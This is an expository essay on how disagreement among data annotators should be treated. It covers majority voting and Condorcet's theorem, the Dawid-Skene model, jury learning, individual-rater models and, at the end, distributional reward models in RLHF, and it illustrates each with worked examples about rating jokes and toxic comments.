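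The opposite inference also fails. People are more willing to blame someone who dislikes chocolate than someone who dislikes blue cheese, but the person who dislikes chocolate may be reporting his own taste accurately.

Even if surveys proved that "funny" means "funny to me", we would still need to know why each rater answered as she did. A rater who said a joke wasn't funny because she missed the pun may be mistaken by her own standard, even if all ten raters agree that both sides of the disagreement can be right.

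## When does a majority label make sense?

The simplest argument for taking a majority vote is that a few raters' mistakes matter less as more people are asked. If four raters understand a pun, a fifth who misses it does little harm to the final label. This argument works best on the error view, where a joke either is funny or isn't, and each label is an attempt at the right answer.

### Condorcet's theorem

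The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, turned this idea into a theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains what it assumes about a choice between two answers:

- One of the answers is correct, whatever the group decides.
- The raters are independent, so learning that one of them is right makes it no more or less likely that another is.
- Each rater has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.

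Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (considering only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows. The raters are like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough tosses, the true side will almost certainly come up more often.

Suppose that five raters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

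- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which raters are right. The probabilities add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With three such raters, the majority would be right 78% of the time, and with eleven, 92% of the time.

If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five raters is right only 32% of the time, and adding raters lowers the figure further. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile and colleagues warn that this can happen with items so complex that most raters get them wrong and the real experts are a minority. The two comedy writers who recognised a clumsy copy would be outvoted in this way, even though Hume would trust them over the other raters.

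Voting can also fail when everyone is better than chance but some people are much better than others. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the first rater's labels would be more accurate on their own. The usual reply is that we rarely know in advance who the best rater is.

### Mistakes that raters share

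Raters usually work alone, but they can still violate the independence condition by making the same mistake for the same reason. They may have read the same vague instructions or learned the same meaning of a word. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe independence as "notoriously violated" in real votes.

Suppose that 75 out of 100 jokes are straightforward, and each rater is right about them 90% of the time. The other 25 depend on an old meaning of a word that few people know, and each rater is right about those only 10% of the time. Each rater is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right on about 99% of the straightforward jokes but on fewer than 1% of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 75%, compared with 84% if each rater had a 70% chance of being right on every joke.

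Hiring more raters would hardly help. A thousand raters would get almost every straightforward joke right and almost every other joke wrong, so the figure would stay at 75%. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of the theorem that allows for such cases. In their version, large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. If a dataset builder suspects a shared mistake, explaining the old meaning to the raters would help more than paying for more votes.

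### Dawid and Skene's model

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. They wrote about errors in patients' records, but *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes their model as one of the most influential in crowdsourcing.

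The model gives each item a hidden true label and each rater an error table. For jokes, the table gives the probability that the rater says yes to a funny joke and the probability that she says yes to an unfunny one. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists the other assumptions: each rater behaves the same way throughout, the true label is the only thing about an item that affects raters' answers, and their errors are independent once we know the true label.

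If we knew the true labels, we could work out the error tables by counting. If we knew the error tables, we could estimate the true labels. Since we know neither, we alternate:

1. Start with a rough probability that each joke is funny, such as the share of raters who said yes.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the error tables. A joke with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a funny joke and 0.2 of an unfunny one. The average of the probabilities estimates how common funny jokes are.
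3. Use the error tables to calculate a new probability for each joke.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

To see how step 3 works, suppose that half of all jokes are funny. Raters A and B are barely better than chance, each saying yes to 60% of funny jokes and 40% of unfunny ones. Rater C says yes to 95% of funny jokes and only 5% of unfunny ones. A and B say yes to a new joke, and C says no. We multiply the share of jokes of each kind by the probability of each rater's answer:

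- if the joke is funny: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009
- if it isn't: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076

The probability that the joke is funny is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.076), or about 0.11. A majority vote would label the joke "funny", but C's answer outweighs the other two.

People now use the same method when the raters are language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several models label the same items and each may have its own systematic bias, and says it beats majority voting when the raters make different kinds of errors. But models trained on largely the same text may make the same kinds of errors, which would violate the independence assumption.

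The guide also describes an extension called GLAD, which takes account of how hard each item is. If α is a rater's ability and β is how easy the item is, the probability that the rater is right is:

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only half the time when β is 0. So if able raters split evenly over a joke, the model can explain the split with a β near 0, meaning that the joke is very hard to judge. That explanation may be wrong, because someone who loves puns and someone who hates them can each find a pun very easy to judge.

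### Three raters against two

Neither model allows for raters who apply different standards correctly. Suppose that A, B and C share one sense of humour, and D and E share another. All five understand every joke and answer exactly as their own standard requires. They label 100 jokes, and the two groups disagree about 30 of them:

| | D and E say yes | D and E say no |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C say yes | 35 | 15 |
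| A, B and C say no | 15 | 35 |

The majority label always follows A, B and C. Dawid and Skene's method soon does the same if we start it from the share of yes votes. When only A, B and C find a joke funny, the probability that it is funny starts at 0.6. The starting probabilities fit the answers of A, B and C slightly better than those of D and E, so the method estimates lower error rates for A, B and C and gives their answers more weight. After one round the probability is about 0.95, and it quickly approaches 1.

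The method then treats 50 jokes as truly funny. D and E said yes to 35 of these and no to 35 of the 50 that count as unfunny, so their error tables give them 70% accuracy on both groups. A rater with A's sense of humour who clicked the wrong button on 30% of the jokes would get about the same score, even though D and E never clicked the wrong button, missed a pun or misapplied their standard.

Suppose the builder hires two more people who share D's and E's sense of humour. The raters with that sense of humour now have the majority, by four to three, and A, B and C become the raters with 70% accuracy, although nobody has changed a label.

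A defender of the error view could say that D and E are still wrong about the 30 jokes, since people can follow a bad standard consistently. But she needs evidence other than the majority vote, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent. A, B and C agree because they share a standard, so their three votes are hardly better evidence than one. D's and E's votes aren't independent either, so the evidence about who is right is closer to one vote against one than to three against two.

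The labels also suggest that D and E aren't making random errors. Two raters who were each wrong at random 30% of the time would agree on about 58% of the jokes, but D and E agree on all 100, which a builder who looks only at their accuracy scores will miss.

### What does the majority label mean?

Suppose that A, B and C say yes to a joke and D and E say no. What the label "funny" means depends on which view of disagreement is right:

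| View | The majority's "funny" | The minority's "not funny" |
|---|---|---|
| Error view | An estimate of whether the joke is funny | A mistake, if the estimate is right |
| Contextualism, with personal standards | A report that the joke is funny by most of the raters' standards | A correct answer about other standards |
| Expressivism | The most common attitude | A less common attitude |
| Relativism about taste | A verdict that is true by the majority's standard | A contradictory verdict that is true by the minority's standard |

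Condorcet's theorem supports only the estimate in the first row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that jury theorems need a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and that judgements of taste may lack one. However, the correct answer can be a fact about what people think of the joke, if that fact is settled before the vote. The question "Would most readers find this funny?" therefore suits the theorem if the builder specifies the readers. The raters are then predicting those readers' reactions, and five independent predictions can be more accurate than one.

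When raters are asked "Do you find this funny?", the majority label is the most common reaction among them. It is no more likely to be correct than a minority answer, because each rater is describing their own reaction. If the builder drew more raters fairly from some larger group, their answers would give a better estimate of how many people in that group enjoy the joke.

A relativist can also use majority labels. He can train a comment filter on A's, B's and C's verdicts and say that it follows their standard, but he can't call D's and E's labels noisy just because they were outvoted. Noise means something like a slip, in which a rater fails to give the answer her own standard supports. D and E made no such slip on either Kölbel's or MacFarlane's view. A relativist can still call a rater noisy if she clicked at random or missed the pun in a joke she would have enjoyed.

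A set of majority labels doesn't always follow anybody's standard. Suppose one rater enjoys puns and slapstick, another enjoys puns and satire, and a third enjoys slapstick and satire. Each kind of joke gets two votes out of three, so the majority label for every joke is "funny", although no rater enjoys all three kinds. A relativist could say the labels are true by an invented standard that nobody has, but a company couldn't then claim that its filter matches the taste of most of its raters.

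### Whose answers lose the vote?

How often this matters depends on how much real raters differ from the majority. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared individual raters with majority labels on eight yes-or-no tasks: one about hate speech, one about whether a text is positive, and six about emotions such as joy and disgust. They calculated Cohen's kappa between each rater's labels and the majority labels on the same items.

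The majority labels for joy agreed with most raters to about the same degree. For disgust, however, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority labels, and agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive. The majority labels therefore poorly represented the answers of about a third of the raters in each group.

Some of these raters may have been careless, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. If few of the comments express disgust, that may also have lowered kappa. On the other hand, each rater's own answer counted toward the majority label. With only about three or four labels per item, this probably made raters look closer to the majority than they were.

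Among the raters who judged whether texts were positive, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority labels, compared with 0.37 for Black raters, a statistically significant difference. The differences by gender and political affiliation weren't significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviations within the two groups, which were 0.26 and 0.27. A rater's race is therefore a weak predictor of whether that person will disagree with the majority. But even a small gap may matter if a filter trained on the labels makes millions of decisions.

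Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing each rater's labels, anonymously where possible. The percentage of yes votes on each item isn't enough, because if several jokes each get 40%, those votes could come from the same people every time or from different people for each joke.

Raters often disagree about toxic comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. That figure is high partly because it counts disagreements about whether raters would be comfortable seeing a comment on any platform, as well as whether it was toxic.

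### How good is a perfect copy of the majority?

A classifier that always predicts the majority label gets a perfect score when tested against majority labels, but many people may disagree with its decisions. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to measure this disagreement in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They wanted to compare a classifier with each rater's "primary label", the answer the rater would give most often if she saw the same item many times without remembering her earlier answers.

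Raters sometimes give an answer other than their primary label, and Gordon and colleagues estimate how often from cases in which people labelled the same item twice. If a rater departs from her primary label with probability q each time, she will contradict herself with probability 2q(1 − q). On comments where raters split about six to four, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes q about 0.176. For a comment with six votes for "toxic" and four against, the researchers estimate that 54% of the labels are primary labels of "toxic", 28% are primary labels of "not toxic" and 18% aren't primary labels.

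They then removed the estimated slips from five datasets and scored a perfect copy of the majority against the remaining answers. For toxicity they used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic comment than to a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. The other figures are the percentage of answers that the copy matched:

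| Task | Score against all individual labels | Score after removing estimated slips |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Majority labels lose little when raters identify objects or word meanings, but a great deal when they judge toxicity or credibility. The difference between the columns shows how much of the disagreement the method attributes to slips. For adult content the columns barely differ, so nearly all of the disagreement seems to be stable.

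On the toxicity task, the majority label matched only 49.4% of individuals' stable "toxic" answers. Gordon and colleagues also tested a real toxicity classifier, whose ROC AUC fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against individuals' stable answers.

The estimates are rough. The credibility result comes from 50 articles and 26 raters, none of whom answered twice, so the researchers had to estimate slips by predicting each person's answers from those of similar raters. They also tested this method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times. The method moved ROC AUC about a third of the way from the uncorrected figure to the figure based on those people's most common answers.

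These scores measure how many people would disagree with a classifier, not how many of its decisions are wrong. Someone who accepts the error view could say that a classifier with a score of 0.726 is right about nearly every comment and that the people who disagree with it are mistaken. A rater can also give stable answers because of a misunderstanding, such as reading an unfamiliar slang word in the same wrong way every time.

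Newer methods try to preserve the minority's answers during training. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group raters by how often they agree with each other, take a vote within each group, and train a model on the separate results. In a Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, for example, they divided eleven raters into three groups. They tested the method on 40 datasets in 18 languages and report that it performed significantly better than training on majority labels or modelling each rater separately.

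Belay and colleagues' method would put A, B and C in one group and D and E in another, which is better than treating D and E as inaccurate. But they score their models against majority labels, so their results show that information about the minority can help a model predict the majority, not that D and E will be happier with its decisions. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that this way of testing persists because a model usually gives a single output and researchers have few other ways to judge its quality.

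### One decision for everybody

Sometimes a system has to give a single answer. A website must leave a comment up or take it down, even if its raters are split six to four. Gordon and colleagues criticize testing models against majority labels, but they accept that if the goal is to agree with as many people as possible, the best a classifier can do on a single item is predict the majority's answer.

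One argument for majority labels is that they disappoint fewer people. If six people want to keep a joke and four want to remove it, keeping it disappoints four and removing it disappoints six. This argument doesn't depend on whether the majority is right, so realists, contextualists and relativists can all accept it. It still holds when disagreement is faultless and Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply.

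The calculation assumes that the raters resemble the people the decision affects. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where many researchers recruit raters, are younger and more often white than Americans overall. A few very active raters can also supply a large share of the labels. Raters aren't elected representatives, so a company can't call a decision democratic just because most of its raters agreed with it.

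Raters also need to know what decision their labels will support. Fleisig and colleagues describe a study in which some people judged whether clothes matched a description, while others judged whether the clothes broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that the clothes broke the dress code than that they matched the description. So a majority that calls a joke "offensive" might not want a website to remove it.

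Even with suitable raters and a clear question, the same people may be outvoted every time. Suppose that A, B, C, D and E all use a website whose filter follows their majority labels. Over 100 jokes, D and E each get 30 decisions they disagree with and the others get none, for a total of 60 unwelcome decisions. If the website followed D and E on half of the disputed jokes, everyone would get 15 unwelcome decisions, but the total would rise to 75. Majority labels keep the total as low as possible, but D and E get all of the unwelcome decisions. Whether that is fair is a moral question, and no answer to it follows from any of the theories of disagreement.

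The website may be able to let users set their own filters instead, or use jury learning to choose whose predicted answers count. If it has to make one decision for everybody, it can still consider how much a bad decision would hurt each side. Suppose that four of the ten raters find a joke about a recent disaster offensive and six don't. If seeing the joke is three times as bad for each of the four as losing it is for each of the six, keeping it does twice as much harm as removing it (4 × 3 = 12, compared with 6). Dataset builders sometimes make a similar choice when votes are tied. In several languages of AfriHate, a hate speech dataset that Belay and colleagues used, four raters could split evenly between two labels, and the builders then gave "hate" priority.

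## How does jury learning treat dissenting raters?

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for tasks such as comment filtering, where a website needs one verdict even though people disagree. In jury learning, the developer decides whose answers count, instead of letting the largest group of raters determine the label. She still has to overrule somebody, but she has to say whose views she is following.

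### From raters to jurors

Gordon and colleagues demonstrated the method on the toxicity dataset from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. The dataset contains 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most of the 17,280 raters scored about 20 comments each. Raters also gave their gender, race, age, education and political affiliation, and said whether they were parents and whether religion was important to them.

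Ordinary training would merge the five scores for each comment into one. Jury learning keeps them separate and works as follows:

1. **Predict individuals.** Gordon and colleagues train a model to predict the score that each rater would give to a new comment.
2. **Set the make-up.** The developer says who should fill each seat on the jury, which has twelve seats by default. She might ask for six conservatives and six liberals, reserve a seat for a Black woman, or pick a particular rater.
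3. **Draw a jury.** The program picks raters at random who fit the seats and predicts each one's answer.
4. **Combine the answers.** If the answers are categories, the majority wins. If they are scores, the program takes the average.
5. **Repeat.** The program draws 100 juries with the same make-up, lines up their results from lowest to highest, and reports the middle one.

The first step resembles how a streaming service predicts which films a viewer will like. Twenty scores are too few to learn a rater's views from scratch, so the model starts from what it has learned about the groups the rater belongs to, then learns how that rater differs from them. The task is harder than a streaming service's because the service can use other viewers' ratings of the same film, whereas nobody has rated the new comment. The model therefore relies on the comment's similarity to ones that people have rated.

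Repeating the draw keeps a few unusual jurors from deciding the verdict and shows how much the verdict depends on who gets picked. If 85 of the 100 juries call a comment toxic, the other 15 would have let it through despite having the same make-up.

The jury's make-up can change with the topic. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news-sharing site whose users agree to reserve four jury seats for the people an article is about, such as women when the article concerns women's rights.

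### One joke, two juries

Suppose that 60% of the raters in a dataset are under 30 and the rest are over 60. The model predicts that 80% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones would find a new joke funny. That makes 60% of all the raters, so the majority label is "funny".

Now let the developer use a jury of eleven, which avoids ties. If the program draws jurors at random from two large groups, the results are:

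| Jurors under 30 | Jurors over 60 | Average number of yes votes | Juries that vote yes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7.3 | 90% | Funny |
| 5 | 6 | 5.8 | 58% | Funny |
| 4 | 7 | 5.3 | 44% | Not funny |
| 3 | 8 | 4.8 | 31% | Not funny |

Every row uses the same labels and predictions, and the rows differ only in how the jury seats are allocated. Gordon and colleagues' program can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. To reverse the verdict in the last row, the developer would have to give two of the older jurors' seats to younger ones.

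### Testing the predictions

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments it hadn't seen in training. Its predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives each comment one score for everybody. The standard classifier's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while jury learning's was 0.65 and 0.62.

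The model's predictions were better for whole juries than for individual raters, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the model's estimate of their average score was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

An error of 0.61 is still large for an individual juror. Gordon and colleagues treat scores of 1 or more as toxic, so the model could easily predict a non-toxic vote from someone who would give a comment a 1. The program lets developers inspect each juror's predicted vote, but the combined verdict deserves more trust.

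The researchers also asked 18 people who moderate communities on sites such as Discord and Reddit to design a twelve-person jury for an imaginary platform. The moderators saw sample comments and filled the seats by gender, race and political affiliation. Across the 16 juries that Gordon and colleagues analysed, the average share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters, who were 74% White. The average share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times the share among the raters.

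The moderators' juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The reversals tended to involve more divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, and about the others 37.2% of the time.

It is hard to say how much of the 13.6% comes from the choice of jurors, because the comparison changed both the jury and the model, and the two models give different predictions even for the same ten raters. A better test would use the same model to compare the moderators' juries with juries drawn in the dataset's own proportions. The figure also doesn't show whether the new decisions were better or whether users would prefer them.

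### Whose standard does a jury apply?

Relativists about taste can easily explain the two opposite verdicts on the joke. On their view, a developer who wants a verdict has to choose a standard, and choosing a jury is one way to do so. The raters left off the jury needn't have made any mistake.

Jury learning doesn't fit MacFarlane's view perfectly, because he holds that people assess a claim by their own standard, while a developer usually picks a jury to represent other people. If she finds a joke funny and her jury doesn't, then on his view she should think the jury's verdict is inaccurate, even if she has good reasons to follow it. A mixed jury may also have no standard of its own, since its votes on a series of jokes can produce verdicts that fit nobody's sense of humour.

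A contextualist would prefer a verdict that states whose opinion it reports. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a classifier could report the make-up of its jury and add that 58% of the jurors would probably call the comment toxic. Someone who finds the comment harmless can accept this report, because it only describes what those jurors would probably say. If a different jury gives the opposite verdict, the two reports are compatible. But a website can't act on such a report until somebody decides that this jury's opinion should settle the matter.

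On the error view, the developer should choose jurors who are likely to be right, as Hume would. Gordon and colleagues mention doctors who disagree about a diagnosis when labelling MRI data. Here the developer might give more seats to doctors with a particular background or training. Gordon and colleagues also suggest that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments. A realist could say that such jurors recognise insults other raters miss, so giving them more seats corrects an error.

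The moderators' explanations don't all fit one view. Seven gave some groups more or less voice because of the groups' relevant experience or knowledge, which fits the error view. Six mentioned that a group had suffered discrimination or harm in the past. That may be a good reason to give the group more seats, but it doesn't imply that its members judge comments more accurately.

Whichever view the developer holds, the jury still has to vote. If it splits seven to five, the five are outvoted, just as dissenting raters are when the majority sets the label. The only thing dissenting raters gain is a better chance of being in the majority, and only if the developer gives more seats to people like them.

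A large majority on the jury isn't strong evidence that the verdict is correct. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters make independent mistakes, but one model predicts all the jurors' votes. If the model is wrong about a slang word, it may mispredict most of the votes in the same way. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that taking the median of 100 juries protects against errors about a few jurors but does much less against errors that affect them all.

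### Other ways to model raters

Developers can predict individual answers without choosing a jury. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model with shared layers that process the text and a separate output for each rater. To label a new item, the model predicts each rater's answer and combines the answers by vote.

Jury learning addresses a weakness of ordinary majority labels. Suppose that two posts contain the same insult, but a different group of raters labels each one. One group may vote "hate speech" and the other "not hate speech", although no individual has been inconsistent. If the model predicts every rater's answer to both posts, the verdict no longer depends on who happened to see which one.

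Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had checked for hate speech. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the hate speech and flags little else. The model scored 59.5 at predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. It scored 63.2 at predicting individual raters' answers and took only about two minutes longer to train.

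The Gab raters had labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. The method did less well on emotion labels from 82 people, some of whom had labelled fewer than 100 items, and beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. A separate output for each rater would therefore be a poor choice for Gordon and colleagues' data, where most people rated about 20 comments.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, use a comment's text to decide whose opinion matters. One part of their system predicts which group the comment targets, such as Hispanic people, and another predicts how raters from that group would score it. The system's estimates of the target group's average score were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. A website could use the system to find comments that most people tolerate but the targeted group finds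 offensive, and send those to a human moderator.

Fleisig and her co-authors give two reasons for listening to the targeted group: its members are the most affected, and they probably know most about the harm. The second reason fits the error view, as does the paper's title. But they also say that a text may truly be offensive to some people and not to others. If so, the majority may be wrong only about whether the comment offends the group, and the case for giving the group's reaction more weight has to rest on its members being the most affected.

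Both jury learning and this system need personal information about raters. Belay and colleagues need only the labels, because they group raters by how often they agree. Each group gets one vote, so in their Nigerian Pidgin dataset a group of three raters has as much influence as a group of five.

They could test the grouping on only 15 of their 40 datasets, because in the rest every rater had labelled every item and counted as a separate group. In 11 of the 15, training a separate model for each group gave a higher combined F1 score than training one model on majority labels. The score rose from 23.5 to 51.4 for Nigerian Pidgin sentiment but fell from 67.8 to 64.0 for Tigrinya hate speech.

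Grouping raters by agreement probably captures shared standards of taste better than grouping them by age or race. But it also groups together people who misread the instructions in the same way. Belay and colleagues set the number of groups to the smallest number of labels on any item, so a dataset with three labels per item gets three groups even if its raters have two or six different senses of humour.

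Newer work suggests that developers may not need a specially built model. One task in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* asked teams to predict a rater's label from the rater's ID and the item. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put examples of labels into a large language model's prompt instead of retraining it. They report that this predicted individual raters' labels effectively. Combining the predictions also gave competitive estimates of the distribution of labels.

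### Do demographic groups predict anything?

Jury learning lets developers assign seats by race, gender and politics, which makes sense only if these have something to do with how people rate. Gordon's and Fleisig's teams both tested this on the same toxicity dataset. The table shows how far their predictions of individual scores were off, on average:

| What the model knows about the rater | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig, Abebe and Klein |
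|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Demographic groups | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Answers to a survey about life online | – | 0.79 |
| Demographic groups and survey answers | – | 0.69 |
| Demographic groups and the rater's ID | 0.61 | 0.85 |

In both studies, demographic information reduced the error by about a tenth. Gordon and colleagues got a much larger improvement by also letting the model learn about each rater. Fleisig and colleagues got no such benefit from adding rater IDs, perhaps because their language model processes IDs as text, where an arbitrary number has little meaning.

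Single facts were even less useful. A model given only a rater's gender was off by 1.0, which is worse than a model given no information about the rater. But three facts together did as well as the full set of demographic information: the rater's race, which kinds of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem.

The 0.69 in the table may overstate how much we can learn from groups. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers fitted more than one rater, so the model may partly have learned about individuals.

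*Beyond Demographics* (2025) supports this suspicion. In its experiments, training language models on people's gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve predictions of their ratings. Training them on each person's earlier labels improved the predictions by a relatively large margin. Fleisig and colleagues cite similar results in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, including a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues that found no significant gender differences across several tasks.

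Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, are more optimistic, but they asked a different question, which was how much a text's raters would disagree. Demographic information significantly improved their predictions. They also replaced the real raters with imaginary ones, using 28 combinations of gender and ethnicity. If the predicted disagreement hardly changes, they take the text itself to be controversial. If it changes a lot, they suspect that the choice of raters matters.

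It would be a mistake, then, to treat "women over 60" as if they shared a sense of humour. Jury learning partly avoids it by filling the seats with individuals, who may disagree with most of their group. But if two groups answer similarly, moving seats from one to the other has almost no effect on the vote. If 60% of both the younger and the older raters enjoyed the joke, every jury in the earlier table would average 6.6 yes votes.

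A developer who wants to represent different tastes could assign seats by past labels instead, perhaps using groups like Belay and colleagues'. Users might find this harder to accept, since "four seats for people who agree with rater 31" explains very little. A developer may also have reasons unrelated to prediction for including a demographic group. Fleisig and colleagues, for example, argue that people from different backgrounds should have a say even if they often agree.

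### Predictions instead of people

Jurors in a court hear evidence, argue with each other and sometimes change their minds, whereas the jurors in jury learning never see the item being judged. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only the group vote and the selection of jurors from real juries, and left out deliberation.

A rater who doesn't laugh at a joke may change her answer when another juror explains the pun. Jury learning trains its model to predict the label she would give, including her usual mistakes. If she often misses puns, the model may learn to predict "not funny" for puns she would enjoy if she understood them, and so represent her mistakes as her taste.

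The predictions can also become outdated. If a rater has grown tired of puns in the past five years, the model will keep predicting her votes from her old labels. MacFarlane would say she ought to withdraw those labels, but whether or not she should, they are a poor guide to how she would vote today.

A supporter of jury learning can reply that no website could assemble twelve people for every comment. Ordinary classifiers also make predictions, and on Gordon and colleagues' data they predicted nearly everyone's views less accurately than jury learning did. Raters can also check the predictions made for them. Gordon and colleagues recommend involving affected people in such audits and reporting each group's error separately.

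Fleisig, Abebe and Klein think that modelling individual raters should support recruiting more varied raters, not replace it. A developer could use the predictions to find comments on which a group probably disagrees with the majority, then ask some of the group's members about those comments. This would cost less than asking people about every comment, and the members could give their reasons.

### Who should choose the jury?

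The developer in the joke example could get either verdict by changing the makeup of the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that this power can do harm. If a developer picks racist jurors, even unintentionally, she will get a racist classifier. She might also leave out a group that the comments affect. And a company could blame an unpopular decision on its jury, although the company chose the jurors and decided to follow their verdict.

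Fleisig, Abebe and Klein also warn that the person choosing jurors may not realise whom a comment targets, or may pick jurors who are likely to confirm her own opinion. Their system instead identifies the targeted group automatically. But when they checked 100 comments by hand, it had named exactly the right groups for only 58, and at least some of the right groups for 81. The system also still depends on the researchers' own choice to give the targeted group's opinion special weight.

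Using a majority label still means choosing a jury, but whoever recruits the raters makes that choice without saying so. In Gordon and colleagues' dataset, that jury was 74% White. If developers state the jury's make-up, other people can at least object to it.

How a developer should choose a jury depends partly on the kind of disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "expert-driven" to "democratic" labelling. They say that only people with medical training should label medical data, but that all members of a community should have a say in its norms. On the error view, experts are the natural choice wherever we can test who judges well. If raters disagree without fault, there is no such test, so the developer needs some other reason to favour one jury, and relativism doesn't supply one.

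In American courts, no single person picks the jury, and a lawyer can challenge the other side's reasons for removing a juror. To allow similar challenges to classifiers, Gordon and colleagues suggest that companies publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone try out others. A user whose joke was removed could then check whether replacing two jurors would have saved it, and argue that the replacements should have been on the jury.

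## What does a distributional reward model represent?

The split among a jury's members is visible, but most reward models give each AI reply a single score, which shows no split. A distributional reward model gives each reply a spread of scores instead. The meaning of that spread depends on how raters' choices become scores.

Raters usually see a prompt and two replies, and choose the reply they prefer. Developers turn these choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

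1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The developer adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The model can then score replies that nobody has rated, and the developer uses those scores to train a chatbot, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

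Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding five points to every reply's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Even some gaps are meaningless. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if raters have compared poems only with poems and code only with code, we have no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

### One score for a split vote

Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and 60% of their choices favor A. The formula gives 60% when A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether each rater would choose A six times out of ten or six raters would always choose A and four would always choose B.

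Training can magnify the effect of the modest gap of 0.41. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version of training that scales each reply's probability in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is a number the developer chooses. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A or B. If β is 1, the trained chatbot chooses A over B 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 5, it chooses A 88% of the time.

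Many developers lose the 60% even earlier, because they train on majority labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same replies. Raters preferred different replies on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. They trained a model on the second dataset's merged labels to predict scores from 1 to 5. When raters agreed on the better reply, its scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average. When some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was still 1.34 points. A chatbot trained on these scores would get nearly as much reward for taking a side in a dispute as for giving the reply that everybody liked.

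### Training as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a single score represents when raters differ. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions she was following, the day of the week or a passing lapse of judgement.

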